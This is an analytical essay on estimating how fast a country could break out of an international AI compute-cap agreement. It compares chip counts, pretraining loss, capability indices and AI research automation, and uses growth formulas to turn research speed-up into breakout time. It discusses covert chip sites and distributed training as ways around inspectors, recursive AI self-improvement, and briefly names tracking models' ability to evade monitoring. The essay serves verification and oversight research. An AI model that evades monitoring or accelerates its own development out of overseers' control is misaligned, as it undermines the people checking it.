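# Measuring AI research automation to predict breakout from an AI agreement

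## Breakout time, compute caps and the automation of AI research

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit its parties to stay below some dangerous level of capability. Proposed treaty texts rely on a compute cap, which limits the AI chips a party may hold or the computation it may use for training or research. Chips are suitable for this because inspectors can count them. Whether an agreement can withstand cheating depends largely on speed. Breakout time is the time a party would need, after it stops complying, to reach the AI capability the agreement is meant to prevent. Detection and response time is the time the other parties need to notice the violation and act effectively against it.

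A cap on chips limits only part of what determines breakout time. Parties with the same number of chips can still differ in how quickly they improve their methods, and AI models now do some of that work. This use of AI systems to develop better AI is called AI research automation (or AI R&D automation). If a party's models make its research several times faster, its breakout time may be much shorter than an estimate based only on its chips, and testing those models might then predict breakout better than counting chips again. No agreement of this kind exists, so nobody has checked this idea against a real breakout, and every figure for AI breakout time is an estimate.

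### The one-year goal of the Iran deal

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it means producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons use about 90%. A state's breakout time depends on its enrichment capacity and on the mass and uranium-235 content of the uranium it feeds into the centrifuges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024).

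The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded with six world powers in 2015, capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67% and limited its declared enrichment capacity. Before the deal, Iran would have needed two to three months to make enough material for a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Under the deal, it would have needed at least a year. The agreement does not list that one-year figure as a requirement. US negotiators used it to work out which technical limits to ask for, and Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official at the time, later explained that a year was meant to leave time for an international response.

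The United States left the deal in 2018, and from July 2019 inspectors found Iran exceeding the deal's limits. By March 2022 a State Department official estimated Iran's breakout time at as little as one week.

Breakout time was always a narrower measure than its political use suggested. The milestone for Iran's was enough uranium hexafluoride for one bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out, and a state must still design and build the device. US intelligence thought in 2015 that those other steps would also take Iran about a year, in parallel with enrichment. The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought it more likely to use covert ones. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the breakout concept "does not accurately measure" Iran's nuclear weapons capability. Officials still valued it as a proxy because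 they could calculate it from things inspectors could verify. An AI breakout time would be a rougher proxy, because nobody knows how much computation dangerous AI takes, whereas physicists know how much uranium a bomb takes.

### Open and covert breakout

Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, has described the reasoning behind the one-year goal: Iran must not have the means to break out faster than other countries could step in to stop it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, carry the term over to AI and define breakout time as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities. The same reasoning gives a stability condition for an AI agreement:

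*breakout time > detection time + response time*

Parties can keep breakout time longer than the combined time needed for detection and response either by lengthening breakout time or by speeding up detection and response. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence official, argued in 2021 that Iran would be unlikely to attempt a breakout even if it needed less than a year to complete one, because monitoring under the nuclear deal would almost certainly reveal the attempt. Fast detection can make up for a short breakout time if the other parties can then act.

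The margin can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. Two years later it would need 5.74 months, although the capability gap has not changed, because in this scenario both countries keep installing chips and their computing power doubles every six months. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real country's position. But the mechanism is general, and it is a strong reason to cap chips as well as pause training.

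A party could break out openly by expelling the inspectors and using all its chips for the forbidden work, including those that normally serve customers. The chips that serve customers may be a large share of the total. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed uses half of its compute to make models more capable and 5% for safety, which leaves 45% for customers. Detecting an open breakout takes days, so nearly all of the available time is left for the response.

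An agreement has to meet the condition for both open and covert breakout. In a covert breakout, a party uses hidden chips while appearing to comply. Having fewer chips slows it down, as Corey Hinderstein, who worked on carrying out the Iran deal, observed about secret enrichment. But detection may also take far longer. For example, a party might need 10 months to break out in the open. If the others would notice within a week and act within six months, the condition holds. With only a tenth of its chips, at a hidden site, the same party might need 30 months. If the others take three years to find the site, the condition fails even though breakout time has tripled.

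How long a secret site stays hidden depends on its size. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 130 megawatts, by the figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Analysts who monitor a power grid might notice that, but they might also miss it, because some naval reactors can generate as much off the grid. At the same rate, 10,000 chips need 13 megawatts, and the world already has around 500 data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts. The computation chips deliver per watt also rises about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years the same work needs roughly a quarter of the power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists other sources of evidence, including inspections, infrared satellite images and the records of firms that supply data centers, but says inspectors would struggle to find a site that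 was under water or had strong operational security.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies detecting hidden capacity as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the amount of computation that matters falls. That amount falls as chips and methods improve, and counting chips does not detect improvements in methods.

### What a cap on chips leaves free

A developer makes a large AI model in stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming or mathematics problems, an automatic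 check or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

Both stages depend on many experiments. Researchers test changes to the network's design, data or training procedure on smaller runs before they risk a large one, and most of the changes bring no improvement. The computation used for these experiments is called experiment compute, as distinct from the compute used for the final training run. Serving finished models to customers takes up chips that could otherwise be used for experiments or training.

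Computation is measured here in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap on chips directly limits this physical computation.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computation yield a more capable model. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

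*effective compute = physical training computation × efficiency of the methods used*

Suppose two parties, A and B, are each capped at 10,000 chips and start with the same methods. A does its research without AI assistance, and the efficiency of its methods doubles every year. B's models double the speed of its algorithmic progress, so its efficiency doubles every six months. After two years, A's methods are four times as efficient as at the start, and B's are sixteen times. Each party can still perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, but the original methods would need 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match A's run and 5.5 × 10²⁶ to match B's. To match B, A would need 40,000 chips or a run of 400 days. An inspector would still find both parties within the cap.

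Effective compute simplifies by averaging efficiency gains over different uses, so careful analysts can arrive at different values for the efficiency term. A new method may save more computation on a large run than on a small one, or it may improve a model's programming but not its other skills.

### What the automation of AI research consists of

B's models speed up fairly ordinary laboratory work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The paper sorts the tasks by the two main jobs at a leading developer. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get chips. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor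 them for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and build datasets and practice environments.

The tasks form a cycle. A scientist suspects, for example, that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. An engineer writes the code to train two small models, one on each mix. The runs occupy some chips for a few days. Then somebody judges whether the difference is real and whether it would persist in a model a thousand times larger, and the answer prompts the next idea. An AI system can take over any of these steps, but how much the whole cycle speeds up depends heavily on whichever step stays slow.

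At the time of the workshop, models helped most with coding. They had also begun to do some of the judging, by filtering training data and grading solutions. An employee of one leading company said he had used internal tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. A researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. These are anecdotes from people who know the models' strengths and pick tasks to suit them. Toner and colleagues contrast them with a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down.

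A claim that AI makes research "five times faster" is ambiguous, because it could refer to labour, algorithmic progress or overall capability. Labour speed is how quickly staff finish their tasks. Algorithmic progress also depends on experiments, whose speed is limited by the available chips, and overall capability depends on the size of the training run as well. The three speed-ups can differ widely under a compute cap, because the cap limits experiments and training runs but not the writing of code. Faster labour shortens breakout time only to the extent that it speeds up the other two.

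Workshop participants with strong views disagreed about how far the automation of AI research will go. Some expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation, and others expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. This makes it harder to predict breakout from measurements of automation, since the same test result can support a short breakout time on one set of assumptions and a long one on the other.

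### Where the comparison with uranium fails

A stock of enriched uranium shortens the time needed to build a bomb because some of the enrichment is already done, but it does not make the centrifuges run faster. A more capable AI model also brings a party closer to the forbidden capability, and it can speed up the remaining research as well. Gan assumes that research on the same compute runs ten times as fast once AI surpasses human scientists in every field as it did when AI first automated machine learning engineering. In the resulting scenario, computing power also grows, and the first half of the rise in capability between those two points takes about 15 months, while the second half takes about 3.

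An error in estimating how much a model contributes to AI research can compound, because each improved model helps to make the next, whereas misjudging a country's enrichment capacity by a tenth throws off the estimate of its breakout time by roughly a tenth. Because models contribute to research, a party's breakout time depends on the models it may lawfully keep as well as on its chips, which is why some proposals would set limits based on breakout time itself.

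The Iranian case contains a small version of the AI problem. State Department officials judged that even a full return to the deal would have left Iran less than a year from having enough material for a weapon, because it had learned in the meantime to run more advanced centrifuges. Inspectors can seal a machine or ship out a stockpile, but they cannot remove what engineers know. Such knowledge was a by-product of enrichment, whereas it is much of the output of AI research, and the models that embody it are files that a party can copy to a hidden site.

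### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the list of summit outcomes in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which puts the presidents' next meeting in mid-December. None of these understandings limits computing power, and no compute cap is in force.

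## Which measure best predicts breakout

A party's breakout time depends on how far it is from the forbidden capability when it stops complying and how fast it can cover that distance. Four measures might help inspectors estimate that distance or speed: the chips and computation a party has, how well its models predict text after pretraining, how its finished models score on tests of general ability, and how much AI research its models can do. Each measure has serious advocates, though many of them want to use it to slow down AI companies, not to predict breakout from a treaty.

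### Chips and training computation

The main argument for measuring computation is that inspectors can do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI chips are expensive and specialized, and that training a leading model takes thousands of them. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafts an agreement to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unregulated.

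Owners would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴. A single unregistered cluster is therefore of little use for a banned run, but many together might be enough. A cheat could spread thousands of chips across small sites, train on a different part of the data at each one, and combine the results over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) would extend the registration rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount on 16 H100s. By MIRI's estimate, this would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and require five times as many sites.

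The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as chips, because a fixed limit on computation allows more capable models each year as methods improve. It bans research that advances toward superintelligence, including work on AI algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. That may work less well once AI models do much of the research, because fewer people would know about a secret project.

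The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, takes the opposite approach to research in *AI 2040*. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher sees and run the same experiments, but nobody could copy the models' parameters. Cotra likes the idea but notes that the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

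Open research would remove secret methods as a cause of fast breakout, but it would also give the best methods to anyone with hidden chips. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Plan A would address this by having inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use those methods.

The tools for such monitoring are not ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

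### The 10²⁶ disclosure

The less computation a strong model needs, the smaller the clusters inspectors must be able to find. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. These models include some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said people tend to overestimate how much computation its models use, and that many used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

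The commenter backslashN thought this seemed like "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification, because chips outside the monitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter in the thread, 2001zhaozhao, argued that if frontier training takes less computation than Plan A's designers assumed, and better methods are easier to find, then secret projects are also easier and the pause cannot last as long.

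Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more computation. If one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods have since tripled efficiency, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. Nesov thinks the effect on verification depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require, which the disclosure does not establish.

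A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days, and a party might well hide a site of that size. That weakens any agreement that monitors only frontier-size clusters. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times lower, so methods would have to become a hundred times as efficient before a run at that limit could match one of 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take about four years if efficiency triples every year, or about two if AI assistance doubles the speed of algorithmic progress.

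### Pretraining loss

Loss could reveal some of the progress that chip counts miss. It shows how badly a pretrained model predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, in text that the model has not seen before:

*loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over N tokens, of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)*

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. If the probability is 0.6, the loss is 0.51. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it is 2 in the first case and 1.67 in the second.

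In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published the company's loss figures. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

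Loss would be particularly informative under a compute cap. If two parties pretrain with the same amount of compute and one achieves a lower loss on the same text, its pretraining methods are more efficient. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly argued that loss is a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026).

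Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three problems with using it as a limit (summarized in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behavior.

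oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the scores behind the point about reinforcement learning:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
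| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

A rule against any loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. An agreement would need a shared test set, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could make fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

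In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer cheats a loss limit by building a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. A loss limit would also let developers discover better methods that they could not yet use in a large run. A party that broke the limit could then apply them all at once and catch up quickly. Its published loss would stay flat during the agreement while its breakout time became shorter. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, preferably alongside limits on algorithmic progress.

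### General capability scores

A test of the finished model includes the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because at first every model fails it and a few years later every model passes. To deal with this, the research institute Epoch AI placed nearly 40 benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

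The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its usual form, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))*

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, a model at 140 should score 50%, and a model at 150 about 88%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the scores on record. The notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that no model has to take every test. If some models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much harder the hard one is. The easy benchmark can then help rank old models, and the hard one new models, on the same scale.

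Anthropic's adapted version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to companion notes titled *Epoch AI*. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The two versions nearly agree on one of Kaplan's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 140 in Anthropic's version and 139 in Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)* (2025). But outsiders cannot reproduce a score based on private tests, so the other parties to an agreement would have little reason to trust it.

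The index and loss have disagreed in both directions. The best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Around the same time, developers introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Yet Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but capability indexes showed no matching acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and that this affects benchmark results more than loss. An inspector who followed only one of these measures would have missed one of the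 two accelerations.

Predicting breakout from a treaty would require data on small models, such as those trained with under 10²⁵ FLOP, because every new model allowed under MIRI's draft would be in that range. The index has less data on these models because Epoch concentrates on frontier ones. The size of a point also depends partly on the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not take the same effort as one from 140 to 150. Inspectors could use a score to judge how capable a party's models are, but they would still have to work out which score counts as dangerous and how quickly the party could reach it.

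### The case for research automation

The other three measures describe what a party already has. Research automation bears directly on how quickly it could make something better. The argument for using it to predict breakout goes like this:

1. A compute cap leaves the parties with equal chips.
2. The remaining difference between them is how fast they improve their methods.
3. AI models do more and more of the work of improving methods.
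4. Therefore, how well a party's models automate AI research determines how fast it progresses after it breaks out.

Even people who prefer other measures worry about this capability. Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development before AI systems can automate AI research, because a feedback loop might then produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems even under a loss limit. Kaplan wants developers to track how much AI speeds up AI research, alongside loss, overall capability and the ability to evade monitoring.

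Whether a cap makes chip stocks equal depends on its terms. A treaty that froze existing stocks, for example, would preserve the leader's advantage. Even developers with equal stocks can use them differently. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a developer that normally spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research and cuts this to 20% under a pacing rule. If it broke the rule and returned to 66%, it would more than triple its compute for this research without acquiring more chips. They think robust audits could measure such shares with an error of about 6%.

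One party may also have better methods, better data or a stronger model on the day it breaks out than another party with equal chips. Data may matter most. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the balance may differ at the frontier. A party can buy or copy data without any research ability of its own. But AI models already filter data in leading laboratories, so some of the gains from data may come from research automation.

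It is hard to tell from the evidence whether AI is now driving progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. But ordinary human research may explain much of the recent acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI's loss fell so sharply because the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare compute.

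nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), has a similar doubt about Anthropic, whose ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. OpenAI's scores had sped up by about as much in 2024, when agents were still too weak to explain it, and reasoning models were the likely cause. Anthropic's acceleration might be the same effect arriving a year later. METR's study of Anthropic addresses this question with internal data. If nostalgebraist is right, much of the acceleration was a one-time gain, and an inspector who credited it to research automation would predict too short a breakout time.

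### Other causes of a fast breakout

Even if AI does drive algorithmic progress, a head start can matter more than speed. Suppose a party breaks out with a tenth of the effective compute it needs, and its methods become three times as efficient every year. The table compares three possible advantages. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the final training run and how scarce experiment compute limits research.

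| Advantage | Gap left to close | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 3 times | 25 months |
| AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress | 10 times | 9 times | 13 months |
| Twice as many chips | 5 times | 3 times | 18 months |
| Unused or stolen methods that are 5 times as efficient | 2 times | 3 times | 8 months |

Here the better methods save more time than the research speed-up does, but with a wider gap the speed-up saves more. If the party needed a thousand times as much effective compute, it would take 6.3 years with no advantage, 4.8 years with the better methods and 3.1 years with the speed-up. The better methods act as a head start, which saves the same amount of time however wide the gap is. Doubling the research speed halves the time, so it saves more when the gap is wider.

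Secret methods are the hardest of these advantages to detect. They may fill only a few pages of notes, and a party could accumulate them while obeying every limit on chips and training runs. Chips are easier to find, but a hidden stock of them shortens breakout time because the party can use them for experiments as well as for the final run.

A stolen model can increase both a party's head start and its research speed. A party with weak laboratories that copies a rival's best model immediately gains that model's capability and its ability to automate research. Tests of the party's own declared models would not detect either gain. If the stolen model already has the forbidden capability, the party needs only enough chips to run it, so its research speed doesn't matter.

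Talented researchers also speed up progress, and how much they matter depends on which tasks AI has taken over. If models write the code but people still decide which experiments get chips, a laboratory with a few exceptional scientists may outpace one with better models. As models take over those decisions too, differences in talent should matter less and tests of the models should predict breakout better. Measuring research automation alone would therefore be least reliable in the early stages of automation.

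### When each measure predicts best

Chip counts predict breakout best when the parties' methods are similar and dangerous capability takes more computation than anyone could hide. Publishing methods, as Plan A proposes, would make them similar but would also make every hidden chip more useful. Chip counts become less informative as methods improve.

Loss predicts breakout best when most progress comes from pretraining, and auditors know how much computation each party used and can test every model on the same text, which the parties have not seen. Loss would have been a poor guide to OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because reinforcement learning supplied most of the gains.

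Capability scores are most useful when a party is already close to the forbidden level, because measuring its starting point accurately then matters more than measuring the speed of its research. The scores also work for models of any origin, including stolen ones, if inspectors can test the models.

Research automation predicts breakout best when a party still has far to go and must discover new methods to get there, when inspectors know what chips it has, and when it has no large stock of unused ideas. Its models must also be able to turn faster research work into faster algorithmic progress, even though chips for experiments are scarce. Inspectors also have to test the models the party would actually use, because if it has hidden a stronger one, its breakout will be faster than they expect.

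## From research speed-up to breakout time

An analyst can convert a research speed-up into a breakout time by using a model of how research effort turns into progress. Economists have long built such models, and several groups now apply them to AI. Every breakout time calculated this way depends on how far the analyst assumes a party is from the forbidden capability.

### The basic formula

Let *G*, the gap in effective compute, be the effective compute that the forbidden capability requires divided by that of the largest training run the party could carry out on the day it breaks out. The size of that run depends on the party's chips, not on what the agreement permits. A party with 10,000 H100s that ignored MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could complete a single run of about 100 times that limit within a year, without improving any method.

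If the party gets no more chips, better methods must close the rest of the gap. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, expressed as a natural logarithm, so that *g* = ln 6 = 1.79 if efficiency grows sixfold a year. After *t* years, efficiency has grown by a factor of *e^(gt)*. It reaches *G* when *t* equals the breakout time *T*:

*T = ln(G) / g*

For a 100-fold gap and sixfold yearly gains, *T* = 4.61 / 1.79, or 2.6 years. Doubling *g* halves this time. Widening the gap has less effect because the formula uses the gap's logarithm, so a 10,000-fold gap takes only twice as long to close as a 100-fold gap. The formula leaves out the final training run, which could add some months.

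The sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They scored 179 models with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and then separated the effect of computation from the effect of better methods:

*C = k × ln(F) + b*

Here *C* is a model's capability score and *F* is its training computation in FLOP. The slope *k* is the gain from using more computation with the same training recipe, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three LLaMA families from Meta, because the members of a family differ in size but share a recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, and among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly gain from computation alone, a developer would have needed to multiply it by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

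Estimates differ considerably across the three families. LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain, which would put breakout across a 100-fold gap at 3.3 years. LLaMA 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, which would shorten that to 1.5 years. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, or 6.6 to 2.6 years for the same gap. The 2.6 years in the example is at the fast end of the report's range but well inside the range of Ho and colleagues.

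### Adding labour and experiment compute

Research automation adds labour, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *K* the amount of experiment compute, each as a multiple of its starting level. Let *S* be the resulting speed-up in algorithmic progress. Then:

*T = ln(G) / (g × S)*

The effect of labour on *S* depends on how well it can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If *σ* is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits the result. Their usual formula, called CES for "constant elasticity of substitution", is:

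*S = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ*

The weight *a* is the importance of experiment compute, and it equals 0.5 when the shares are equal. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas form, *S = K^a × L^(1−a)*.

Suppose AI gives a party ten times its former research labour while experiment compute stays the same. With equal shares, Cobb-Douglas gives a speed-up of √10, or 3.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to *S* = 2 / (1/*K* + 1/*L*), which gives 1.8, and even unlimited labour could not raise *S* above 2. The 2.6-year breakout shrinks to about 10 months in the first case and 17 in the second. If the other parties need 12 months to detect and respond, they are in time only in the second case.

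The table gives breakout times for the same 100-fold gap with different amounts of labour. The middle column uses an elasticity of 0.83, which limits the speed-up to 32-fold.

| Research labour | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 22 months | 22 months | 23 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| 100 times | 3 months | 5 months | 16 months |

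The three columns barely differ at twice the labour, so data from the early stages of automation cannot show which column is right. By the time the difference is visible, it may already matter for the agreement.

The weights given to labour and experiment compute also matter. If experiment compute has a weight of two-thirds, ten times the labour speeds up progress only 2.2-fold, even under Cobb-Douglas, and breakout takes 14 months. A 100-day final training run would lengthen the 10-month case to about 13 months. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore move the result across the 12-month line.

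A low elasticity is reassuring only while experiment compute stays fixed. An open breakout could more than triple that compute, as it would for the developer in Dean and Larsen's example. With ten times the labour and three times the experiment compute, breakout takes about 6 months under Cobb-Douglas and 7 with an elasticity of 0.5. Tight compute bottlenecks would slow a party with a small hidden site much more than one that moves its chips from serving customers to running experiments.

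AI labour also uses compute, because AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A capped party would have to divide a fixed stock of chips between AI researchers and experiments.

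### Evidence on compute bottlenecks

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs should be good substitutes. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that abundant AI labour could largely make up for scarce chips.

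But experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted experiments near the size of each company's largest training runs, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

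Neither number is very reliable. Both come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. To estimate research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for the second version. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, gives a very different ratio, with experiments taking about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs about 10%. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

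Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint on acceleration. One pointed out that experiments were already backlogged, waiting for compute.

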